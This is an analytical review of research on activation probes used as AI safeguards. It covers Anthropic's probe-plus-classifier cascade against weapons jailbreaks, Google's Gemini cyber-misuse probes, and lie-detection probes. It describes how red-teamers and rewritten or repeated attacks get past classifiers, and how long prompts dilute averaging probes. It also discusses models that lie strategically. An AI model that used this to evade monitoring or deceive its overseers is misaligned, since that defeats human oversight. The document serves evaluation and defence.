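However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Setting equal refusal rates on WildChat doesn't guarantee equal refusal rates for chemists or biologists, who are most likely to trigger this safeguard by accident. The attacks were also recorded beforehand, so nobody could adapt them to the probe.

To illustrate how much compute a probe needs, Cunningham and colleagues considered one on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They assumed that the model has 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. With one multiplication and one addition per number, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A text classifier based on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The exact dimensions don't affect the argument, because even with twice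 as many layers and activations twice as long, the classifier would still need more than 5,000 times as many operations.

### Why mixing the two scores helps

In the final system, which Cunningham and colleagues designed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, exchanges that stay below the probe's threshold go through without further checks. Those that exceed it go to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits instead of leaving the decision to the text classifier:

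$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final logit above zero. A harmful exchange with a probe logit of 3 and a classifier logit of −1 gets a final logit of 1.2, so the system blocks it even though the classifier alone would have missed it. A harmless exchange with a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −4 gets −0.7 and is allowed, whereas the probe alone would have blocked it.

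Such corrections are possible only if the two make different mistakes. If two scores have random errors with equal variance and correlation $r$, the error of their average has $(1+r)/2$ times that variance. Averaging therefore removes only 5 percent of the variance at a correlation of 0.9, and 25 percent at 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues compared how the classifiers ranked the recorded jailbreak attempts. The probe's ranking correlated less with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's ranking than the small text classifier's did. Consistent with this, adding the probe to the Haiku 4.5 classifier made it substantially more robust, while adding the small text classifier helped only modestly, even though the small classifier takes far more compute to run than the probe.

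The researchers chose the best mixing weights on the same exchanges they used to report the results, which makes every mixture look somewhat better than it is. This probably matters little for the probe, since equal weights did almost as well. The reason the probe's mistakes differ from the text classifiers' is less clear. The probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, while both text classifiers were separate models trained in the same way. A text classifier based on Sonnet 4 might also have made different mistakes from those two, so the low correlation doesn't prove that activations contain information missing from the text.

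### Where the savings came from

On the recorded exchanges, a cascade of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier was more robust than the classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute. On production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges, which implies that the cascade used about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the classifier on every exchange.

The cascade that starts with a probe used about one-eighth as much compute as the cascade of two text classifiers. Let the compute needed to run the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic be 1. The older cascade used about 0.33 for the small model and 0.10 for escalated exchanges, or 0.43 in total. Replacing the small model with a probe, which needs almost no compute, would have cut the total to 0.10, a 4.3-fold reduction. Escalating 5.5 percent of exchanges instead of 10 percent nearly halved that, to about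 0.055.

| System | Compute, with the two-classifier system as 100 | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues highlight a fortyfold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. Relative to separate prompt and response classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Dividing the 2025 system's 23.7 percent overhead by 29 gives 0.8 percent, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1 percent.

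The final system does less well on refusals. It refuses about 0.05 percent of queries, compared with 0.038 percent for the exchange classifier and 0.036 percent for the cascade of text classifiers. Anthropic advertises an 87 percent drop in refusals, but that is relative to the original 2025 system, which refused 0.38 percent. The researchers' own version of the two-classifier design refused only 0.073 percent, so most of the improvement came before they added a probe.

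The probe may not be responsible for the slight increase either. The two systems guarded different Claude models, and the researchers didn't measure them on the same traffic, as a fair comparison would require. They say the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment, but the final system's figure comes from a month of shadow deployment.

### What the red-teaming can show

Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $35,000 to break the systems. Each had to find a single strategy that got detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

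The last column of the table below gives a 95 percent confidence interval for each rate. The intervals assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Cascade of text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
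| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust of the four, but the intervals overlap too much to support a ranking. Across the final system and the separate classifiers, 893,000 attempts found 14 vulnerabilities. The final system received 22 percent of those attempts. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the vulnerabilities would be spread at random over the attempts, and there would be a 15 percent chance that at most one fell on the final system. The same calculation for the two cascades gives 51 percent, so a result like this would be quite ordinary if the probe had made no difference to robustness.

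Combining the counts gives somewhat better evidence for the exchange classifiers. The three systems that use them had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all the systems were equally robust, a result at least this favorable to the exchange classifiers would occur by chance about 4.5 percent of the time.

Even this calculation is generous, because it treats attempts as independent, when one skilled attacker may submit thousands of variations on an idea. The contest also changed. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards, and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria. Better-informed attackers should find more vulnerabilities, so the vulnerability counts may understate how robust the cascades are.

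Discovery times are not enough to rank the systems. The only high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, which the researchers note is the longest minimum time for any system. But that minimum comes from a single case, and a minimum tends to fall as more vulnerabilities are found. For the cascade of text classifiers, the average over five vulnerabilities was 33 hours.

A universal jailbreak, which gets detailed answers to all eight questions, was harder to find. Red-teamers found four for the separate classifiers, one for the exchange classifier and none for either cascade. However, experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of text classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort. It is therefore encouraging that red-teamers found none for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but one may still exist. The researchers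 also learned that bugs in the software around a classifier can act as jailbreaks, however accurate the classifier is.

These tests partly address a concern from Anthropic's 2025 study that probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack. Putting a probe in front of the text classifier didn't make the system easy to break, though the upper end of the interval is a vulnerability rate about three times that measured for the cascade of text classifiers. Anthropic now argues that probes hold up better, because attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. The red-teaming didn't test that claim, because people attacked the whole system rather than the probe alone.

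### Shadow deployment and live use

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the system recorded which exchanges it would have refused but didn't block them. Anthropic's announcement calls it simply "deployment" and describes the 0.05 percent as a refusal rate on harmless queries. But the researchers report it as the share of all queries that the system flagged. If some of the flagged queries were harmful, the false positive rate is lower.

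A shadow deployment gives realistic figures for flags and escalations, and therefore for compute. It can't show how users respond to a refusal, such as by rewording a harmless question or looking for wording that gets a harmful one through. The flag rate also doesn't show how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

Later in 2026, Anthropic began using the same design against cyber misuse. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cyber section of Claude Mythos Preview's system card (the developer's report on its safety tests), the company had already used probes to monitor that model, which it released in April to vetted partners only. In July, the system card for Claude Opus 5 described a two-stage safeguard modeled on Constitutional Classifiers. A probe screens all traffic and escalates what it flags to a trained language-model classifier. The system then combines the outputs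 of both to decide whether to block a conversation.

Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, has the same two stages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the probe escalates traffic that it flags as "cyber related", which suggests a broader filter than the one for weapons. Cunningham and colleagues contrasted their probe, which targets jailbreak attempts, with OpenAI's safeguards, where a fast first classifier picks out sensitive topics such as biology. A topic filter sends more harmless work to the second stage, especially when many customers are programmers. But to evade it, an attacker has to hide the subject of a request, which may be harder than hiding the intent.

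Anthropic trained these cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, then added disguised versions and attacks written by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse. Because the cyber safeguard covers a different subject and has different training data, the 5.5 percent escalation rate and 0.05 percent refusal rate from the shadow deployment may not hold for it. Anthropic's cyber sections for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 don't report either rate or how much compute the safeguard uses.

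They do report attacks on the complete safeguards. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 100 hours on Opus 5 and completed one of the assigned tasks, using prompts specific to that task. It spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions it got one with help from a second, less capable model. Another company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker that asked Fable 5.1 for information on 100 harmful subjects and 100 with both harmful and legitimate uses. The attacker got useful information on none of the harmful subjects and on two of the others.

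These results don't measure the probe by itself, because Fable 5.1 had been trained to refuse some harmful requests and each decision to block also depended on a text classifier. There were also too few testers to give a reliable failure rate, but the design they tested is one that Anthropic uses to block requests.

Anthropic has also used probes to evaluate its safeguards. To measure how often the classifiers block harmless security work, it sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged as related to finding software vulnerabilities, and had a language model grade the samples. Probes can find relevant conversations in a large volume of unrelated traffic with little compute. But the samples leave out everything the probes missed, so they are better suited to studying false alarms than to estimating recall.

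On this sample, Fable 5.1 blocked less defensive vulnerability finding than its predecessor, Fable 5, and did about as well as Opus 5. On a separate, more general sample of cyber-related traffic from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive programming than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Anthropic attributes the extra blocking to a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise describes a temporarily wider margin while the company works on false positives. Because the threshold depends on how dangerous the guarded model is as well as how accurate the classifiers are, refusal rates for different Claude models don't directly measure progress in probes.

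A false alarm also disrupts users less than it once did. When the safeguard flags a request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 also go to Opus 4.8, while biology requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with a drop of about 60 percent for cybersecurity and 40 percent for biology, and says the safeguards are as robust as before. The 55 percent reduction can't be compared with the 0.05 percent measured in the shadow deployment without the number of blocks for Fable 5.1.

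## Google's probes for cyber misuse of Gemini

Google has published more about the accuracy of its cyber probes than Anthropic, which has published little. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared the probes with three Gemini models prompted to do the same job. The best probes performed nearly as well as the best of these models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The main difficulty was getting probes trained on short prompts to work on prompts of nearly a million tokens.

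All the accuracy figures come from test sets, although some of the harmless prompts in them are real user traffic with personal information removed. The probes take only the user's messages as input, not Gemini's response.

### Why cyber misuse is hard to recognise

People who defend computer systems need much of the same help as people who attack them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report series from an industry body, notes that AI which speeds up finding and patching vulnerabilities could also help attackers find and exploit them. Kramár and colleagues give examples of harmless requests that resemble attacks: a question about how hackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, a request for a security review of some code, and a request from a student on a security training platform. Ordinary programming requests are far more common and can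 also resemble requests for attack code.

Sometimes a prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine whether a request is misuse, because a company's security team and a criminal can send the same one. Google partly addresses this by checking who the customer is. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), the company gives trusted defenders and its own teams a version of its newer Argon model without cyber guardrails.

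### The test sets

Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on about 3,200 short examples, only 41 of which were multi-turn attacks. They then measured nine error rates, four on harmless prompts and five on attacks.

The largest harmless set had about 33,000 ordinary coding prompts. Two others contained harmless security questions and harmless conversations about security, which the researchers call hard negatives. The last had 812 very long prompts. The attacks were short requests, conversations that gradually turn malicious, long prompts, known jailbreaks, and requests that a language model had rewritten to make them harder to detect.

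The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. To make them, the researchers took an ordinary coding request, had Gemini recall related public code repositories, and put that code before or after the request. For the long attacks, they put a short harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. This tests whether a classifier can find one bad request in a large amount of harmless code, but not how it handles prompts where the harmful material is itself long.

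The researchers deliberately made the test sets different from the training data, so a probe that had only learned the style of its training data should do badly. The harmless training prompts came from a different Google product than the harmless test prompts. The researchers set the thresholds using harmless prompts unrelated to coding, while the short harmless test prompts were all about coding.

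### What happens to an average over 900,000 tokens

Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains a harmful request of 100 tokens that score 5 each, while all the other tokens score −1. A linear probe that averages over tokens gives

$$\frac{100 \times 5 - 899{,}900 \times 1}{900{,}000} \approx -0.9993$$

Without the harmful request, the average would be −1. The averages for harmless prompts vary by much more than 0.0007, so no threshold could separate the two cases. In Google's tests, the mean probe missed 99 percent of the long attacks.

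An attention probe can do better because it learns which tokens should count. Google's version first passes each activation through a small neural network, which turns it into a shorter list $y_j$ for token $j$. The probe then computes a weighted average:

$$\text{total} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

The learned list $v$ determines each token's harmfulness score, and $q$ determines how much that score counts. Each pair of these lists is called a head. Google's probes typically have ten heads and add up their totals.

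Attention helps less as prompts get longer. Suppose the 100 harmful tokens have $q \cdot y_j = 5$ and all other tokens have 0. Each harmful token then gets $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of an ordinary one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful request gets 94 percent of the weight and the total is 4.7. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it gets 1.6 percent and the total is −0.9. Training on short prompts doesn't push the probe toward a higher ratio, since 148 to 1 is plenty there. Google's attention probe missed 88 percent of the long attacks and flagged none of the harmless long prompts. This is the opposite of the problem Kramár and colleagues describe, which is that attention probes trigger too often on long prompts.

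### Taking the maximum

The researchers' first alternative, MultiMax, replaces each head's average with its highest-scoring token:

$$\text{total} = \sum_h \max_j\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

With one head, the example prompt now totals 5 no matter how much code surrounds the request. But longer prompts are more likely to contain a stray token that causes a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores high at random, 0.1 percent of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens contain such a token, compared with 59 percent of those with 900,000 tokens. A developer who tested only on short prompts would hardly notice the problem.

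The rolling attention probe is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}, \qquad \text{total} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

A long prompt can't dilute an average over ten tokens. If all ten count equally, a stray token that scores 5 among nine that score −1 gives an average of only −0.4, whereas ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 5 give 5. But the window offers little protection if the stray token also has a high attention weight. If its weight were 148 times that of each neighbour, the average would rise to 4.7.

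| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Moving average, linear | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
| Trained with attention, used with MultiMax | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
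| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

As in the examples, both probes that average over the whole prompt miss nearly all the long attacks. The probes that take a maximum over single tokens catch nearly all of them but also raise many false alarms. Anthropic's moving-average design also takes a maximum at the end, and it flagged 75 percent of the harmless security conversations in Google's tests.

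Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling attention probe for their further experiments. A variant trained with rolling windows and then used with MultiMax had a slightly lower weighted error, 2.50 percent, but its results varied far more between training runs.

Linear probes may be able to perform better than these results suggest. In a separate experiment on public datasets, the researchers' linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression, which is also a linear classifier. They attribute the gap to having tuned their training setup for larger probes. If they used the same setup for the Gemini tests, part of the mean probe's 6.18 percent error reflects poor training. Better training wouldn't fix the problem with long prompts, though, because averaging dilutes a short request whatever the weights are.

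The same experiment suggests that plain attention is good enough when the text is similar to the probe's training data. The attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.975, slightly above the 0.969 of attention probes used with MultiMax.

### Training on long prompts instead

The most direct solution is to include long prompts in the training data. An attention probe trained this way had a weighted error of 2.38 percent, the lowest of any probe, so the attention design can handle long prompts when trained on them.

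But training it took 22 times as many resources. Kramár and colleagues store the activations of a single layer and reuse them, so they can quickly try many designs on short texts. Long prompts produce too much data for this. Google hasn't published the size of Gemini's activations, but with 8,192 numbers per token, as in Llama-3.3-70B, and two bytes per number, a 900,000-token prompt would take up nearly 15 gigabytes. The activations of the whole training set no longer fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

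A 22-fold increase may be acceptable for a developer who trains one probe and keeps it for a year, but it matters more for someone who wants to compare thousands of designs.

### Letting a language model design the probe

Kramár and colleagues at Google used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 probe designs, starting from the code for an attention probe. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best.

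Early in the run, AlphaEvolve produced MultiMax on its own, with an added learned weight for each head. Its more complicated final design uses the lowest value of each feature as well as the highest, scales the features by learned amounts, and penalises large or overlapping weights during training. The early design had a weighted error of 2.87 percent on the final tests, and the final design had 2.53 percent. When the researchers simulated repeating their training and selection procedure, the rolling attention probe beat the final AlphaEvolve design 51 percent of the time, so neither is clearly better.

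The rolling attention probe is better evidence than AlphaEvolve's probe that a good design can handle long prompts after training only on short ones. The researchers present AlphaEvolve's probe as evidence for this claim, and its weights were trained only on short prompts. But the search that produced it also scored candidate designs on some long prompts, so it favored designs that work on them.

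Some of the search's early progress came from lucky random starting weights rather than better designs, so Kramár and colleagues began averaging over several starts. Late in the search, the code filled up with comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because the instructions had asked for crazy suggestions. The team estimates that the search closed about half the gap between the original attention probe and a perfect one. In the final comparison, which used different training data and error weights, the error fell 28 percent, from 3.53 to 2.53 percent.

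The choice of probe design mattered more than the random start. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starts and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. Keeping the best start lowered the weighted error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical start, while switching from the mean linear probe to the best design lowered it by about 4 points.

### Whether the probes beat the language models

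To rank the classifiers by a single number, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard negatives a weight of 2. One can reproduce their totals by averaging the error rates within each of these groups first:

$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{50\,\overline{\text{FPR}}_{\text{ordinary}} + 5\,\overline{\text{miss rate}} + 2\,\overline{\text{FPR}}_{\text{hard}}}{57}$$

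For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the three averages are 0.5, 11.5 and 16.9 percent, which gives 2.04 percent.

Misses still matter under these weights, because the weights apply to rates and attacks are rare. If 100 prompts in a million are attacks, missing one more of them raises the weighted error as much as 1,000 extra false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Error | Flash | Pro | Rolling attention probe | Flash Lite | Mean linear probe |
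|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Hard negatives flagged, short | 14% | 7% | 7% | 26% | 11% |
| Hard negatives flagged, conversations | 20% | 13% | 11% | 15% | 8% |
| Short attacks missed | 9% | 16% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| Long attacks missed | 6% | 13% | 3% | 55% | 99% |
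| Attacks over several turns missed | 14% | 21% | 26% | 27% | 63% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 9% | 11% | 2% | 11% | 70% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 21% | 34% | 42% | 42% | 48% |
| **Weighted error** | **2.04%** | **2.21%** | **2.64%** | **3.71%** | **6.18%** |

Flash and Pro both did better than every probe in the study by Kramár and colleagues, including the one trained on long prompts. This contradicts the researchers' statement that the rolling attention probe used with MultiMax, which has a weighted error of 2.50 percent, "outperforms all LLMs". They also write in the caption of their first figure that their probes do better than language models.

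The selected probe beats Flash Lite, mostly because Flash Lite missed 55 percent of the long attacks. Long prompts are evidently a problem for small text classifiers too.

The gap between the selected probe and Flash is 0.6 percentage points. The probe raises more false alarms on ordinary traffic, which adds about 0.4 points to the gap, and its additional misses add another 0.4. It also flags fewer hard negatives, which reduces the gap by 0.3. The probe flagged about 10 of the 812 harmless long prompts and Flash about 6. Because ordinary traffic is weighted so heavily, this difference of about four prompts accounts for a third of the gap.

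The error bars are too wide to rule out a tie. For a language model, they show how much the result could change with a different sample of test prompts, while for a probe they leave out that uncertainty and show only how much the result could change with a different set of 100 random starts. Wide error bars also don't show that the classifier with the higher measured error is more accurate. The evidence supports the researchers' more modest claim, elsewhere in the paper, that their best probes perform comparably to Flash and Pro at a tiny fraction of the cost.

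The order does change if misses count for less. The researchers originally gave misses a weight of 1, which puts the selected probe's error at 0.88 percent, Pro's at 0.94 percent and Flash's at 1.32 percent. They abandoned that weight because the probes then missed too many attacks. The selected probe, for example, missed 70 percent of the rewritten attacks.

The comparison also favors the probes because their thresholds can be adjusted to suit each weighting. The language models only answered yes or no, so they made the same mistakes under both. McKenzie and colleagues had avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to two possible verdicts, which gives a score with an adjustable threshold. Flash might have done better under either weighting if Google had done the same.

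The baselines could also be stronger, since all three language models were prompted classifiers, whereas Anthropic compared its probes with models trained for the task. Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would help, but they did try eight other prompts. None reduced both false alarms and misses, so better instructions alone probably wouldn't help much.

### Sending the uncertain cases to Flash

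The researchers also combined the probe with each language model in a cascade that sends a prompt to the language model only if its probe score falls between two thresholds. To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues started by sending every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe classify prompts from both ends of its ranking, treating the lowest-scoring ones as harmless and the highest-scoring ones as attacks. Moving one threshold doesn't change the errors or the number of calls avoided at the other end, so at each step they could move whichever threshold added the least error per call avoided.

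The added error can be negative. Suppose each false alarm on ordinary traffic adds 50 points to the error and each missed attack adds 5. Suppose also that the 1,000 lowest-scoring prompts include two harmless ones that Flash would wrongly flag and four attacks that it would catch. If the probe clears all 1,000 itself, the system avoids 100 points of error and adds 20, for a net reduction of 80, and saves 1,000 calls to Flash.

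Google's cascade sent about 8 percent of prompts, chosen by score, to Flash, and its error rate was lower than Flash's own 2.04 percent. Sending a random 8 percent would give an expected error rate of 2.59 percent, just below the probe's 2.64 percent. The probe missed fewer long attacks and known jailbreaks, while Flash missed fewer rewritten attacks and attacks over several turns.

Kramár and colleagues say a cascade that beats Flash costs about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. That is hard to reconcile with the 8 percent of prompts escalated. If all prompts cost the same, escalating 8 percent of them would cost about one-twelfth as much as Flash, and a cost of one-fiftieth would allow only 2 percent. The escalated prompts may have been shorter than average, or the two figures may describe different thresholds. An appendix gives the escalated share at the lowest-error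 setting as about 3 percent, which matches neither figure. Any of these numbers would mean a large saving, but a developer budgeting for such a system can't tell which one to use.

The accuracy gain is less certain than the saving. Most of the error bars overlap. The researchers also plotted the cascade's results by trying different thresholds on the test data, which makes the best threshold look somewhat better than it would on new prompts. They consider this a minor issue because they varied only one parameter.

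Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every cost level, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning before it answers. So a more expensive model is not necessarily better for the difficult cases.

### Rewritten attacks

The probe did worst on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten. Before the rewriting, the selected probe and Flash each missed 8.6 percent of the short attacks. Afterwards, the probe missed 42 percent and Flash missed 21 percent. To check whether the rewriting had made the requests harmless, Kramár and colleagues had a language model compare Gemini's responses with those of a version of Gemini without safety training.

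The known jailbreaks had the opposite effect on the probe, which missed only 2.4 percent of them. The extra text in a familiar jailbreak may itself be suspicious enough to raise the score. A good result on published jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a probe will handle new wording well.

A cascade helps only against rewritten attacks that reach Flash. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the safeguard.

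The miss rate for single prompts clearly understates what a determined attacker can achieve with repeated attempts. The researchers tried giving the attacking model feedback over ten rounds, but this worked no better than ten separate first attempts. After they used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacking model's instructions, 26 percent of single attempts succeeded. If every request had that same chance on each attempt, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once with 95 percent of requests. The true share is lower because some requests are much harder than others.

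An operator who counts flags for each account could still notice someone who keeps trying, because a probe that misses 42 percent of rewritten attacks flags the other 58 percent. Kramár and colleagues mention such user-level measures as a complement to their own work.

They also recommend against making a cascade's decisions partly random. Switching randomly between two pairs of thresholds would let an operator meet an exact cost target, but an attacker could resubmit the same prompt until the more lenient pair applied. Randomness also isn't needed to reach the lowest error.

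### What Google has deployed

Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the probes in public versions of Gemini, but they don't say which design Google chose or how many real prompts it flags. They also don't say whether a flag blocks the response or leads to a second check. By comparison, Anthropic has published escalation and refusal rates for its weapons safeguard, though only from a shadow deployment.

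Google has since had more reason to rely on such safeguards. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed cybersecurity as one of four areas where the company's models might come to pose severe risks. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it could no longer rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the point where it would significantly help people carry out major cyberattacks.

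Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on how much cyber misuse the safeguards cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the safeguards that operate while the model is running include "introspection probes", prompted and fine-tuned classifiers, fixed text-matching rules, and monitors that check the model's written reasoning. Kramár and colleagues credit a Google team called "Gemini Introspection" with adding probes to Gemini, so the introspection probes probably continue the work they describe. Google also monitors accounts for deliberate misuse after launch. thezvi complains that the description of the safeguards is vague and attributes this to trade secrets.

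Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an article about Argon's general release, describes three layers of protection against jailbreaks. Google first analyses the request and the surrounding conversation. Internal components then check for dangerous inputs that seem harmless, and a monitor tracks the model's reasoning and can stop a conversation that becomes a problem. The internal components could be probes, but the article doesn't specify.

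Google has kept this general approach for its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026), Carbon's safeguards build on Argon's and include real-time defences against misuse. Google is again giving access first to a limited group of cyber defenders, and plans to refine the safeguards before opening the model to developers and the public.

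## Probes that look for lies in chat models

Lies are harder to identify from text alone than requests for attack code, because whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes. If a chatbot names Sydney as the capital of Australia, it may be lying or it may have the fact wrong, and the answer looks the same either way. Probes are appealing here because a model's beliefs, if it has any, should show up somewhere in its activations. But someone first has to collect lies and label them correctly to train the probe.

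### What counts as a lie

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to evaluate deception detectors. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

Misleading behaviour can be a reflex rather than a strategy. A dog that whines as if it needs the toilet, then runs out to play, has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, it probably isn't reasoning about what the owner believes. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only a reflex. Role-play is also ambiguous, since a model playing a dishonest character may just be following instructions to write fiction. A prompt can also change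 what a model believes for the length of a conversation, which makes its false answers sincere.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute avoid the question of intent by defining a lie more broadly, as any false statement that the model believes to be false. They acknowledge that this definition creates a circular problem, because proving that a model secretly holds a belief is itself a kind of lie detection. A test set can therefore contain only lies that somebody has already detected in some other way.

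Bad labels are also a practical problem. One benchmark puts models under pressure to answer questions about hazardous science, and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly under harmless wording. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the key for 34 percent of the supposed lies and 13 percent of the honest answers. Some of the supposed lies may therefore have been correct answers that the key marked wrong.

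Most training data for these probes comes from telling a model to lie, because that is the easiest way to get labelled lies. This is a serious limitation. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector almost perfectly separated instructed lies from truthful answers but barely detected lies the model told without instruction.

### Apollo's probe

The usual starting point is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Cooney and colleagues, who rebuilt the paper's probe, describe its design. The training data pairs true and false statements of fact with system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) that call for either honesty or deception. Goldowsky-Dill's team cut off the last five words of each statement and fit a linear classifier to the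 activations of the last five remaining tokens, at a single layer. To score a new response, they average the probe's scores over all its tokens.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reported that a probe monitoring Llama-3.3-70B reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of strategic deception that were not in the probe's training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported a recall of at least 96 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate.

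Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that recall only by copying what appears to be a mistake in the released code. The code pooled the tokens from all the harmless responses and set a threshold that 1 percent of tokens exceeded, rather than one that 1 percent of responses exceeded. With the threshold corrected, recall on a set of role-played deceptions fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. The original threshold must therefore have been too low and flagged more than 1 percent of harmless responses.

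Pooling can have this effect because long responses contribute more tokens. Suppose 98 harmless responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring −1, and two more have five tokens each, all scoring 3. A threshold just above −1 looks strict enough because it flags only 10 of the 9,810 tokens, about 0.1 percent, but it flags two of the 100 responses.

The correction leaves the AUROC unchanged, but at the corrected threshold the probe would miss more than a quarter of the role-played deceptions.

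### Asking the model whether it lied

After the model answers, Cooney and colleagues ask it whether it lied in its last message, and their own probe reads the activation at the token where the model replies yes or no.

The researchers trained the probe on questions about which country a famous city is in. Different system prompts told the model to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The researchers kept only questions the model answered correctly under neutral wording and discarded honest answers followed by a false confession. In the remaining data, a confession ("yes") always follows a lie, but a denial ("no") can follow a lie or an honest answer. A probe that detected only the word "yes" would miss every lie the model denied, so training pushes the probe to distinguish an honest "no" from a dishonest one.

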